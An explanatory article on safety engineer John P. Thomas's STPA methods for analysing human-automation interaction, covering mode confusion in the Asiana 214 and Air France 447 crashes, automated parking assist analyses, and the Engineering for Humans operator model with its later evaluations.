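# John P. Thomas on human operators, mode confusion and the "Engineering for Humans" extension to STPA

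## How does Thomas explain mode confusion?

John P. Thomas is a safety engineer who directs the Engineering Systems Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Before moving into research, he worked as an engineer in the aerospace, automotive, defense and telecommunications industries. In 2018 he published the *STPA Handbook* with Nancy Leveson, the MIT professor whose theory of accidents underlies his work. Much of that work concerns machines that people operate or supervise. According to MIT's *Dr. John P. Thomas*, such systems may "inadvertently induce human error". Clumsy automation and mode confusion are two ways this can happen, and engineers may find them hard to foresee.

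A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds. An airliner's autopilot will climb, descend or hold its height depending on its mode, and some modes change without anyone selecting a new one. Mode confusion is an operator's false belief about which mode the automation is in or what that mode does. An automation surprise is an event in which the automation does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. A crew can be wrong about a mode for some time before the aircraft surprises them.

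Both ideas come from aviation research that predates Thomas's work. In the 1990s the human-factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how pilots lose track of modes, and found evidence that some design features make this more likely. Leveson and her colleagues used those findings to categorize troublesome features that engineers could look for in a software specification. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues wrote in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design* that automation had removed many kinds of operator error but created new, technology-induced ones, because designers gave most of their attention to problems inside the computer. The vocabulary had reached accident investigation by 2009, when Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* treated the crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 near Amsterdam as an automation surprise and gave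 a chapter to automation training and "buggy mental models".

Thomas's contribution is to put the operator's beliefs into the same engineering diagram as the software.

### The control loop

The diagram comes from STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's accident model. Under STAMP, losses come from inadequate control, which can happen while every part is working, whereas many older safety methods look for parts that break. Thomas (2018) illustrated this with the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*, a talk to human-factors specialists in Norway. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, their touchdown sensors sent a momentary signal. The software responded by shutting down the engines, as its requirements specified, and the lander fell to the surface. Engineers had first planned to start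 that software after the legs were out, but moved the start earlier to reduce the load on the processor. The problem would have been hard to see by examining only the sensors or only the code.

The basic unit of a STAMP diagram is a loop, which Thomas (2020) describes in four parts in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*. A controller (a person, a computer or an organisation) sends *control actions* to a process and receives *feedback* from it. The controller contains a *process model*, which is its set of beliefs about the process's present state, the ways that state can change, and how the process's variables should relate to each other. Feedback and other information update these beliefs. The *control algorithm* determines what the controller does based on them.

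In a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, the computer's process model is a few stored values for speed and distance, and its algorithm is code. The driver's process model, usually called a mental model, is what he or she thinks the car is doing. The driver uses training, habit and judgment in place of code.

Thomas labels the controller in this loop "applicable to" both humans and computers. His reason is practical. The driver controls the cruise control, which in turn controls the brakes and engine. Treating both the driver and the cruise control as controllers lets an engineer put them in one diagram and ask what each one believes, where that belief came from and what would happen if it were wrong. As Thomas put it in the Norwegian talk, "human and technical considerations cannot be isolated".

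The price is a thin picture of a person. A box marked "beliefs" has no obvious place for tiredness, or for the fear of failing in front of an instructor. Thomas presents this as a tradeoff: the more complex a model of human behavior becomes, the less well the engineers who have to use it understand it. (Engineering for Humans, the extension he later developed with Megan France, adds some detail inside the box.)

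### From the loop to a hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method for applying this to a system before an accident happens. It has four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis: the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
2. Model the control structure, a diagram of all the controllers with commands passing down and feedback passing up.
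3. Identify unsafe control actions (UCAs).
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would take an unsafe action, or why the system would fail to carry out a safe one.

The second step keeps the work manageable. An analyst could never go through every combination of events in a modern aircraft, so Thomas starts with a few abstract boxes, such as air traffic control, flight crew, automated controllers and physical processes, and adds detail only as the analysis requires.

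In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could cause a hazard. STPA has four possible answers: the controller does not give the command when safety requires it; the controller gives it when it is unsafe; the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or the command stops too soon or goes on too long.

Each UCA is a sentence with four parts: the source controller, the type, the control action and the context. One of Thomas's examples is "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd when vehicle is moving". The source is the computer, the type is "provides", the control action is the command to shift into park, and the context is the moving vehicle. The context is essential because shifting into park is safe when the car is stationary. Adding "shall not" before the verb turns the sentence into a requirement for the software. Thomas also gives a version in which the driver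 provides the park command while the vehicle is moving. It has the same structure, but the remedy has to be different because engineers can't program a driver to follow a requirement.

For human controllers, most of the analysis happens in the fourth step, where the analyst asks what a person would have to believe for the unsafe action to look sensible. Thomas uses the example of American Airlines flight 191, a DC-10 that lost its left engine during takeoff in 1979. The pilot followed the standard procedure for an engine failure, raising the nose to 14 degrees and slowing to 153 knots, a speed at which the aircraft should have climbed safely. But the loss of the engine had damaged hydraulic lines, and the slats on the left wing (surfaces that extend from its front edge to provide lift at low speed) had retracted. This raised that wing's stall speed from 124 knots to 159. The aircraft rolled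 left and crashed, killing all 271 people on board.

Here the UCA is that the pilot decreases speed below stall speed. A pilot would do that if they believed the stall speed was lower than it really was. Thomas lists the feedback problems that would produce such a belief. A cockpit indication still showed the slats as extended. The light that should have warned of a disagreement between the slats and the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, both drew their power from the missing engine. The first officer had no stick shaker because the manufacturer sold it as an option and the airline had not bought it. Twelve other pilots later flew the same situation in a simulator, and none could prevent the crash.

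On flight 191, physical damage had cut off much of the feedback. In Thomas's main example of mode confusion, the aircraft's automation was working, so the confusion is harder to blame on bad luck.

### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall at San Francisco International Airport. Three passengers died and 49 people suffered serious injuries, according to *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A captain training on the 777 was flying the approach by eye. The instructor beside him was the "pilot monitoring", who watches the instruments and handles other tasks.

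The autopilot moves the control surfaces, and the autothrottle moves the thrust levers. The flight director only displays pitch and roll guidance for a pilot to follow, and each pilot's side has its own switch for it.

In Thomas's account, the aircraft is too high on its descent. The pilot flying disconnects the autopilot and moves the thrust levers to idle. The autothrottle then switches to a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control airspeed. The pilot flying calls for both flight directors to be turned off, which is standard procedure. The pilot monitoring replies "okay", but the flight director on that pilot's side stays on. At 500 feet the aircraft reaches the right path and speed, but it keeps sinking and crosses below the path. The pilot flying pitches up to slow the descent. The autothrottle does not "wake up" to add thrust, so the engines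 stay at idle, and the crew tries to abandon the landing too late.

Thomas warns that this version is oversimplified, and it leaves out how the episode began. Lacagnina (2014) describes this in *Mismanaged Descent*, drawing on the NTSB's full report. The pilot had selected "flight level change speed", a mode in which the aircraft heads for whatever altitude the crew has set, because he believed it would bring him down faster. However, he had already set 3,000 feet, the altitude he would need if he had to abandon the approach. The aircraft was below that, so the autopilot and autothrottle started a climb. The pilot reacted to this automation surprise by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling back the levers. His quick and understandable response put the autothrottle into the mode that he went on to misjudge.

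Once in HOLD, the autothrottle stays there until one of five things happens. Thomas lists them:

- The aircraft reaches the target altitude set on the control panel.
- The pilot engages a new pitch mode or a new autothrottle mode.
- The autothrottle arm switches go off.
- The pilot manually commands thrust past the thrust limit.
- The autopilot is off and both flight director switches are off.

The first condition could not help because the target was above the aircraft and the aircraft was descending. Nobody did the second, third or fourth in time. The crew had met the fifth except for one switch. The NTSB concluded in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) that if both flight director switches had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have changed to its speed mode and held the approach speed of 137 knots. Asiana's pilots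 had an informal practice of turning both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. The instructor followed this practice loosely, and the two were never off together.

In the UCA that Thomas picks out from the last seconds of the flight, the pilot flying commands pitch-up with low airspeed. According to Lacagnina's account, the instructor said "It's low", which could have meant either the speed or the height. The pilot apparently took it to mean the height and pulled back on the column.

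Thomas finds three false beliefs behind this action. The pilot believed that thrust was increasing, or would increase, to match the higher pitch. He believed that the autothrottle would engage automatically to increase thrust. He also believed that both flight directors were off, after asking for this and hearing "okay".

Thomas then identifies what feedback was missing. For the belief about the flight directors, nothing showed the pilot flying the state of the other pilot's switch. For the belief about the autothrottle, he had too little feedback to determine whether it would leave HOLD. Thomas's diagram shows no separate gap for the belief about thrust. That belief follows from the other two, since anyone who expects the autothrottle to wake up will also expect the thrust to rise.

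The cockpit did contain evidence against that last belief. The levers were at idle, the airspeed indicator showed the speed falling, and a display had indicated the change to HOLD for ten seconds. According to William Bramble, one of the NTSB's investigators, the crew did not use this evidence because people look where they expect to find something, and a crew that thinks the autothrottle is managing the speed will check the speed less (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*). The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low airspeed, and the pilot flying took at least 24. The false belief therefore made the pitch-up seem safe and also drew attention away from the instrument that would have exposed it. Thomas's basic loop shows feedback changing beliefs but has no arrow for beliefs changing which feedback a person looks at.

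### Thomas's recommendations and the NTSB's

Thomas drew his recommendations from an analysis of the whole accident using Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), the STAMP method for accidents that have already happened. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an analyst using CAST records each controller's safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the contextual reasons for them and the flaws in its mental model. The controllers in this case include the crew, Asiana, Boeing, and the Korean and American aviation regulators. Thomas's slides refer readers to a 2018 paper that he wrote with Shem Malmquist, a former 777 captain. This is probably *Learning from Accidents That Are a Consequence of Complex Systems*, which MIT's publication list dates to 2017.

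Thomas counts 25 recommendations from the analysis, but his printed list has 24 because it skips numbers 13 and 14 and uses number 4 twice. Each has codes linking it to the unsafe actions and false beliefs it addresses. One is for Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to consider letting the autothrottle wake up in HOLD. Another is for the airline to find out why crews commonly ignore callouts and adjust the procedures accordingly. The last is to identify and close the gaps in the certification process that let poor design decisions through.

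Thomas reports that most of these were absent from the NTSB's recommendations. The exception he names is a low-energy alert, which would warn a crew that is both too low and too slow. This overstates the difference. The NTSB made 27 recommendations, of which 15 went to the FAA in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) and four to Asiana in a second *Safety Recommendation* (2014). Eleven of those 19 concern how crews fly the aircraft and how its automation works; the others deal with injuries, evacuation slides and firefighting. The eleven include training on when the autothrottle gives no protection against low speed and more manual flying for Asiana's pilots, both of which are also on Thomas's list. The NTSB also asked for a special review of how the 777's automation controls airspeed, which comes close to his point about certification. On a generous count, perhaps a third of his list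 has some counterpart in the two letters.

"Most" therefore holds, but a list of two dozen items was bound to include things that a list of eleven did not, so the content of the extra items is more informative than their number. On callouts, the NTSB told Asiana to reinforce adherence to its procedures, whereas Thomas wants to know why pilots were not adhering. He also wants a mechanism for finding errors in manuals and training, and a policy that someone reviews reports of unintuitive automation. Neither letter has an equivalent, and the history of the accident suggests a need for one. Rosenkrans quotes Roger Cox, another NTSB investigator, on an Asiana ground instructor who knew about the autothrottle's exception and called it an "anomaly". The airline did not change its manuals or ask Boeing about it.

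The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew. It gave the probable cause as the mismanaged descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to go around. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and flight director systems, and their inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, as a contributing factor, alongside nonstandard communication, weak training in visual approaches, poor supervision and fatigue. Boeing strongly disputed even this contributing factor, according to AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*. Still, the NTSB's view was closer to Thomas's than the probable cause alone suggests, because it attributed the loss of speed control to the pilot's "faulty mental model" of the automation and called for a less complex design as well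 as better training.

The two accounts differ on how the pilot came to be wrong. In Thomas's account, he reasons well from a false premise. He believes that both flight directors are off, and infers that the autothrottle is not in HOLD and so will wake up. The NTSB instead concludes that he misunderstood the autothrottle's logic. Lacagnina reports that he told investigators the autothrottle was "always working", and a pilot who thinks that has no need to reason about flight directors. His words seem to favor the NTSB's account. If that account is right, an indicator showing the state of the other pilot's switch, the obvious fix for the gap that Thomas identifies, would not have been enough to save the flight. Making the autothrottle wake up in HOLD might have been enough under either account, because the pilot's belief that it would wake up would then have been true.

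The record on better training, the natural alternative, is discouraging. The ground instructor whom Cox described said he had warned the accident pilot's class about the exception. A participant in the investigation disputes this in an account published by Informa Markets, writing that the instructor who taught the class did not understand the exception either. Four years after the crash, when the exception had become widely known, the same writer rode in the cockpit of a United Airlines 777 and asked the captain whether the autothrottle would wake up from HOLD with the thrust at idle, and the captain answered incorrectly.

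## How does "Engineering for Humans" find operator errors before a system is built?

Thomas analyzed Asiana flight 214 after it had crashed and the pilot had told investigators what he had been thinking. An engineer designing a new car or cockpit has to guess what a future operator might wrongly believe. Basic STPA requires the engineer to ask why that operator would act unsafely, but offers little help in answering. Megan France set out to fill this gap in *Engineering for humans*, her 2017 master's thesis at MIT. France wrote that others had tried to add guidance on human behavior to STPA, but that no widely accepted and easy-to-use method had emerged.

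One earlier attempt was another MIT thesis, Cameron Thornberry's *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2014). Thornberry objected that traditional hazard analyses treat the operator as a part with some probability of failing, if they consider the operator at all. A probability of "human error" does little to explain an accident or show an engineer what to change. Thornberry therefore added two categories of causes to the three that STPA already had for human controllers. One is flawed detection and interpretation of feedback, in which the person misses or misreads available information. The other is the "inappropriate affordance of action". An affordance is an action that a design makes possible or natural, such as pulling a handle.

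Thornberry tested the five categories by revisiting an existing STPA analysis of the In-Trail Procedure, a proposed way for aircraft following the same route to change altitude. The new analysis produced more causes and some new unsafe control actions. This is weak evidence for the categories, since anyone who rechecks an analysis will probably find more.

Like Thornberry's work, Engineering for Humans examines how people take in feedback, but it organizes the analysis around a small model of the operator's thinking. Leveson, not Thomas, advised both theses. Thomas and France developed the method in a study of automated parking with four engineers from General Motors, which sponsored the research. All six presented the work at an MIT workshop (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016, *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*). France and Thomas (2017) then applied the method to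 an airliner in a short conference paper, *Engineering for Humans*.

### The model of the operator

The basic STAMP loop has one box for everything a controller believes. The new model divides those beliefs into three kinds:

- **Process state:** which mode the machine is in, and what stage of its operation it has reached.
- **Process behavior:** what the machine will do in that mode, and how it will respond to the operator's actions.
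- **Environment:** things outside the operator's control, including what other people and machines are doing.

Mode confusion can involve a system's state or its behavior. A driver might think a parking system is on when it is off, or know that it is on but wrongly expect it to brake for a shopping cart. In these terms, Thomas and the NTSB disagreed over whether the Asiana pilot was mainly wrong about state or behavior.

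People form or change their beliefs during the *mental model update*, when they notice and interpret information. France and Thomas point out that people are more likely to notice a change if it is conspicuous or if they expect it. The basic loop left out this effect of expectations on attention. Time pressure and limited attention also affect the update.

*Control action selection*, in which the person decides what to do, comes after the beliefs. At this stage the analyst considers the operator's goals and any other tasks competing for attention. The analyst also asks whether the action is a practiced skill, the application of a rule, or something the operator has to work out from general knowledge. France and Thomas took these three categories from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen.

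France and Thomas kept the model simple for the engineers who would use it, but they also hoped human-factors specialists would use it to express their knowledge in a form other engineers can follow.

### Working through one unsafe action

The method has five steps:

1. Identify the UCAs, as in basic STPA.
2. List the mental model variables, which are the things the operator could be right or wrong about.
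3. Find flaws in the mental model, meaning ways the operator could be wrong about each variable.
4. Find flaws in the mental model updates that would explain how the operator came to be wrong, or stayed wrong.
5. Find reasons why the operator might select the unsafe action, including when the beliefs are correct.

Green and colleagues demonstrated these steps on Automated Parking Assist (APA), a feature that steers a car into a parking space and in some versions also brakes, changes gear and accelerates. Their main example is a UCA in which the driver does not brake "when auto-parking" and the computer does not react to an obstacle.

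The variables for the second step come from the context of the UCA. The driver could be wrong about whether APA is on, whether the computer is reacting appropriately, and whether there is an obstacle in the car's path.

In the third step, the analyst goes through the three kinds of belief. For process state, Green and colleagues suggest that the driver thinks APA is on when it is off. For process behavior, the driver thinks APA is reacting properly and will brake. For the environment, the driver thinks there is no obstacle, or sees one but doesn't realize the car is heading for it.

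The team also provides prompts to help analysts think of flaws they might otherwise miss. A belief about state may be wrong because the machine changed modes automatically or ignored an earlier command. A belief about behavior may come from past experience or from what the machine does in another mode. The prompts also distinguish a driver who believes that no pedestrian is in the way from one who knows they don't know whether the way is clear, and who may therefore stop to check.

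One of the team's examples, a driver who wrongly believes that APA is on, does not fit its UCA. In that UCA the car is parking itself, so APA must be on and the belief would be correct. Green and colleagues repeat the mismatch in the fourth step, where they suppose that APA disabled itself and that the driver either did not notice the change or noticed it without understanding it. That accident is believable, but it belongs to a different UCA, in which the driver does not brake for an obstacle after APA has turned off. The team later reworded the UCA without "when auto-parking", which would allow the belief, but the accompanying list of variables no longer includes whether APA is on.

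The mismatch matters because the two situations need different remedies. A louder signal that APA has turned off would not help a driver whose APA is still on but has failed to detect a wall. An analyst can catch this kind of mistake by checking that each supposedly false belief would be false in the context the UCA describes.

In his 2018 talk in Norway, Thomas paired the same UCA with two beliefs that pass this check: the driver thinks that APA has detected the obstacle and that APA will brake. He showed only a question mark for the fourth step, but the prompts suggest possible answers. The driver may have seen the car brake for obstacles before, or the dashboard may show that APA is active without showing what it has detected.

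Thomas's talk also included a real product that could easily create such a belief. Volvo's XC60 came with City Safety, an automatic braking system, as standard, but pedestrian detection was part of a separate $3,000 package. A driver who knew only that the car could brake by itself might reasonably expect it to brake for a person. Thomas added that in the incident he was discussing, even the optional package would most likely not have worked, because the driver accelerated. So a driver could be wrong both about whether the car had pedestrian detection and about how pressing the accelerator would affect it.

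### When the driver's beliefs are true

The fifth step covers cases where a driver knows what is happening but still acts unsafely, which an analyst looking only for false beliefs would miss. Suppose the driver knows that APA is on, that it hasn't reacted yet, and that there is an obstacle in the way. Green and colleagues give three reasons why this driver might still not brake. The driver may not know that the brake pedal works while APA is on, may decide to turn APA off instead, or may still be waiting for APA to act.

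Not knowing about the pedal is arguably another false belief about how the car behaves, so an analyst could also have found it in the third step. It appears in the fifth step because the team's list of variables did not include the pedal. This overlap does little harm as long as the analyst finds the problem in one of the steps.

The other two reasons are closer to pure decisions. A driver who waits is right that the computer hasn't reacted, but may not know how late it normally brakes. Braking earlier, or showing the driver that the computer has detected the obstacle, would help. A driver who turns APA off has chosen a sensible response, but it may take too long. An engineer could decide what the car should do when someone turns APA off halfway into a space, since turning it off creates another hazard if the car releases the brakes and keeps rolling.

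An analyst can do all of this with a list of commands and a rough idea of the feedback, so Green and colleagues recommend using the method before there are prototypes or detailed simulations. Changes are also cheaper at that stage. If the analysis shows that drivers will need to know whether APA has detected an obstacle, the engineers can include that feedback in the design instead of adding a warning light to a finished car.

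### Mode confusion at the steering wheel

Thomas's talk contains a clearer case of mode confusion. The driver turns on APA and then briefly grabs the steering wheel. This turns APA off, but the driver still believes it is on and will control the steering, and so does not steer.

Here the driver changed the mode without intending to, as the pilot did on Asiana 214. It is natural to grab the wheel if the car seems to be getting too close to something, and the driver may be looking at the gap rather than the dashboard when APA turns off.

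The engineer can use the model's three stages to sort the possible remedies. To improve the mental model update, the engineer could add a sound or a steering wheel vibration when APA turns off. To make the false belief true, the engineer could have APA resume steering when the driver lets go, although that might surprise a driver who meant to take over. The engineer could also have the car stop whenever APA turns off during a maneuver, so the false belief would do less damage.

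Thomas's wording has the same flaw as the braking example. His UCA is that the driver does not provide steering commands "when auto-parking", but by then the car is no longer parking itself. A more accurate version would be that the driver does not steer when the car is moving into a space and APA is off. In that context, both of the driver's beliefs are false and the scenario is consistent.

### Comparing four parking systems

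Green and colleagues also used the method to compare four versions of APA. They numbered the versions by the levels of driving automation defined by SAE, the engineering standards organization, with "2a" and "2b" for two designs within Level 2. Each version automates everything the previous one does, and more.

| Design | What it automates | Driver UCAs | Computer UCAs | Total | Shared with the previous design |
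|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Steering | 42 | 5 | 47 | – |
| Level 2a | Adds braking | 41 | 13 | 54 | 40 |
| Level 2b | Adds shifting and acceleration | 38 | 28 | 66 | 43 |
| Level 3 | Adds detecting and responding to obstacles and events | 44 | 28 | 72 | 60 |

The driver's UCA count changes little as the computer takes over more of the work. It falls from 42 to 38, then rises to 44 in the most automated design. A driver who no longer has to brake can still brake at the wrong moment, or fail to brake when the computer doesn't. The computer accounts for 23 of the 25 UCAs added between Level 1 and Level 3.

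In the last step, from Level 2b to Level 3, the computer is given the job of watching for obstacles, and only the driver's UCAs change. The driver's list loses six UCAs and gains twelve. All 28 of the computer's UCAs stay the same, probably because detecting obstacles gives it a new reason to brake or steer but no new command.

These figures count kinds of unsafe action and are not accident rates, so the Level 3 design could have the most driver UCAs and still have the fewest crashes. An action that drivers take every day counts the same as one that might never happen, and an analyst who divided the contexts more finely would get larger numbers.

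Another example from Thomas's talk shows why a count of UCAs is a poor measure of danger. Some cars have a "monostable" gear shifter, which springs back to the same position after each use. The US road safety regulator criticized one such shifter because it "provides poor tactile and visual feedback". A driver may therefore get out in the mistaken belief that the car is in park. According to Thomas, the Audi A8 had a similar shifter, but its software applied the parking brake if the driver got out. The same driver UCA could appear in an analysis of both cars, though the Audi is much less likely to roll away after the mistake.

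The overlaps between the designs can also reduce the work of analyzing them. Analyzing each design from scratch would mean identifying 239 UCAs. If the team began with the 47 for Level 1 and added only what was new at each stage, it would need to identify 96. This would help a manufacturer that releases a slightly more capable system every few years. The reduction is probably smaller for the later steps of the method, because a UCA's causes can change even when its wording doesn't. For example, a driver might fail to brake out of inattention if the car never brakes for itself, or because they are waiting for the computer to brake if it usually does.

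### Air France flight 447

In their 2017 paper, France and Thomas applied the method to a far more serious case, the 2009 crash of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. When ice clogged the aircraft's pitot tubes, which measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The confused crew put the aircraft into an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. They did not recognize the stall in time to recover, and the aircraft hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

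The paper takes a single control action, increasing the aircraft's pitch, and asks how it could contribute to a loss of lift or a collision with the ground. The pilot flying might:

- fail to raise the nose when the aircraft is at risk of hitting terrain;
- raise the nose during a stall or when approaching one;
- stop before reaching the target pitch;
- keep raising the nose until the aircraft leaves its safe flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely.

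France and Thomas develop the second of these because raising the nose in a stall makes the stall worse. They ask, "Why in the world would a pilot do that?"

Their answer works backwards through the model from the action. In selecting the action, the pilot may want to climb because he knows the skies are clearer higher up and thinks the aircraft will be easier to control there. He believes the aircraft is not in a stall and is in "normal law", the mode in which the Airbus's computers prevent a pilot from stalling it. In fact it has changed to "alternate law", in which they do not. His training in high-altitude stalls was inadequate, so when he updates his mental model, he does not expect a stall and takes the shaking for ordinary turbulence.

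Unlike the beliefs in the parking example, these fit their context. The aircraft is in a stall, so the pilot's belief that it is not must be false. The belief about normal law explains why he would see little danger in pulling the nose up even if he had doubts about his speed. France and Thomas suggest making the change to alternate law more conspicuous and training pilots better in high-altitude stalls.

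The scenario is persuasive as an explanation, but France and Thomas wrote it five years after French investigators published a detailed report on the accident and its human factors. It shows that the model can represent the main elements of a complicated accident. It is harder to say whether an analyst would have found them beforehand. The UCA mentions only the stall, not the flight law, so an analyst deriving variables from that context alone would have missed the flight law. Someone working on the A330 before it flew would have needed to know the aircraft well enough to add the flight law to the list of things a pilot could be wrong about.

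## How well does the method work, and how has it been revised?

A designer needs the method to work before a crash, which the Air France example could not show. The later studies are mostly demonstrations, in which an analyst applies the method to a system and presents the results. To run a test that the method could fail, a researcher could compare its results with those of another method, have two teams analyze the same system separately, or check whether real operators form the beliefs an analyst predicted.

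### Three demonstrations

Cabosky (2020), in *Application of hierarchy to STPA*, an MIT thesis that Thomas advised, analyzed a highway traffic assistant proposed by the company Zenuity. It was a Level 2 feature, so the driver would have to keep supervising it. Cabosky described the system at three levels of detail, used the human-factors extension, and reported significant insights into the design at every level. This supports the advice to start the analysis before there is a detailed design, although it rests on Cabosky's own judgment of what counts as an insight.

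*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) tailored STPA to mode confusion and applied it to the autopilot system of the Boeing 777, the aircraft type involved in the Asiana 214 crash. The example shows how an analyst can trace mode confusion to poor feedback and write requirements to prevent it. But the NTSB had reported on the 777's modes nine years earlier, so the example isn't evidence that the approach would have found such problems first.

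Hindsight is less of a problem in *The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft* (Basnight, 2025). A tiltrotor takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an airplane. Most pilots have trained in only one kind of flying. Basnight first used CAST to analyze two accidents involving the MV-22B Osprey, a military tiltrotor, and then used STPA to analyze a generic design whose "autopylon" tilts the rotors automatically as the airspeed changes.

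In one of Basnight's scenarios, a pilot hovering at 50 feet arms the autopylon and expects it to start working at 30 knots. But the pilot has not engaged it, and the computer is taking its commands from the other pilot's flight director. The aircraft speeds up with its rotors still upright. If neither pilot tilts them by hand, the aircraft may lose lift or become uncontrollable. Basnight recommends displays that clearly distinguish "armed" from "engaged". He also recommends a protection that moves the rotors at critical airspeeds when the autopylon is off, which would help even if the pilots stayed confused.

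The scenario is specific enough for a designer to act on, but it is less clear how much of it came from the method. Basnight is an Army aviator and notes that this misunderstanding is already common in military helicopters. An analyst without that experience might have followed the same steps and missed it.

### Comparisons and tests

Basnight also compared the results with those of three traditional analyses from a NASA study. Those analyses dealt with failures such as the loss of two gearboxes. They included little about what the pilots would believe, and some relied on the assumption that the crew would respond correctly. Basnight concluded that the traditional analyses would not have led to the design changes that STPA suggested.

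The comparison isn't fair, because NASA's analysts studied a different aircraft, with four rotors on a tilting wing, and concentrated on its propulsion system, while Basnight was looking for mode confusion and found it. To learn which method finds more, a researcher would have to apply both to the same aircraft and the same question. Thomas's (2020) comparison of basic STPA with three older methods on a cooling system has a related weakness. He notes that he selected the STPA results to show how the methods differ.

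The University of Warwick paper *A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions* comes closer to checking predictions against behavior. It describes how to turn an analyst's predictions into tests of a highly automated prototype car with a safety driver on board. In the main example, the driver brakes too late for a roundabout while the automated driving system is off. The analyst predicts that the driver believes the system is on, that it will slow the car, and that the roundabout is still far away. A possible cause is a delay in the display that shows whether the system is on. The testers deliberately introduce that delay, and the car passes if the driver does not form the false beliefs.

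The Warwick team used scenarios of this kind in simulation and on a real vehicle. Such a test could show that a predicted cause produces the predicted belief. But the testers would need to find out what the driver believed, because a driver who misjudges the distance also brakes late. They would also learn nothing about false beliefs the analyst had not predicted.

### Is the picture of the operator too simple?

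Phillips, a transport researcher in Norway, and two Dutch colleagues applied France's model to a problem at a port in the Netherlands. When a container terminal closes, the port's managers put up signs directing trucks to a holding area, but many drivers ignore the signs and block the road outside the terminal. In *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations* (2021), Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten identified 92 unsafe control actions and more than 400 scenarios that could explain them. They then designed 29 measures that they believed would together help to avoid all of these scenarios.

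Phillips and colleagues turned to France's model because they found that the *STPA Handbook* gave analysts little guidance on human perception and action. The complaint is fair, since Thomas and Leveson published the *Handbook* a year after France's thesis and many analysts will use it as their main guide. Phillips and colleagues liked the model because it fits STPA's terminology and engineers can understand it. But they object that people don't control things the way machines do. Emotions and tiredness affect people's decisions, and people often work toward a goal by trial and error.

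As an alternative, they wrote prompts based on a theory in which thinking emerges from a person's interaction with their surroundings. These prompts suggested that a driver might go to the closed terminal to see whether it was really closed, or call colleagues to find a way around the diversion. Checking the terminal is hard to place in France's model, where an operator forms a belief before acting on it, because this driver acts in order to form a belief.

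Some of the other additions are less new. One is that a driver who knows the route well may drive "on autopilot" and miss the signs, but France's prompts already cover familiar actions at the wrong moment. Phillips and colleagues also wrote the new prompts after finishing the first analysis, so they were taking a second look. They had interviewed two port management representatives and planned to speak to the people in the system later. Interviewing a few truck drivers might have improved the analysis more than either set of prompts.

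The port study gives some support to Thomas's case for a model that engineers can understand and use, since a team used France's questions to develop a list of practical measures for a traffic problem. But a simple model is enough only if it captures most of what matters, and the study could not establish whether this one does.

In *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control*, Monkhouse and Ward (2024) raise a different objection, to how the Engineering for Humans diagram places the human at the top, above the automation. They think this suits a person supervising a machine, perhaps in a factory. In a car with lane-keeping assistance, however, the driver and the computer may both be turning the wheel, so neither is simply supervising the other, and the car's path depends on their combined steering. They therefore propose a different model of vehicle control for these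 cases.

STPA allows two controllers to act on the same process, and the parking analysis already included drivers who brake or steer for themselves. Unsafe combinations of commands are harder to handle, because a UCA describes one controller's command. A small push on the wheel from the driver and another from the computer might each be safe alone but unsafe together. An analyst could write the computer's push into the context of the driver's UCA, but would have to think of that combination first. Thomas's own laboratory has also seen a need for more than the basic diagram. Andrew Kopeikin's 2024 MIT dissertation there extended STPA-based analysis to teams of controllers that collaborate.

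### The 2024 scenario method

Thomas's main revision concerns loss scenarios, the fourth step of STPA. Identifying unsafe control actions has a strict format, but writing scenarios felt ad hoc to people. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) gives the scenarios a format too. He dates the first trial to 2016, so the new approach was developed around the same time as Engineering for Humans.

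The analyst begins with four broad scenarios for each UCA, one for each part of the control loop where the problem could arise. For a driver who does not brake when an obstacle is in the car's path, they might be:

| Class | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behavior | The controller receives correct information but still acts unsafely | The camera shows the obstacle, but the driver does not brake |
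| 2. Unsafe feedback | The information does not adequately show the situation | The obstacle is in a blind spot, and no sensor detects it |
| 3. Unsafe control path | The controller acts safely, but the process does not receive the right command | The driver presses the pedal, but the signal does not reach the brakes |
| 4. Unsafe process behavior | The process receives the right command but responds unsafely | The brakes respond, but the car slides on ice |

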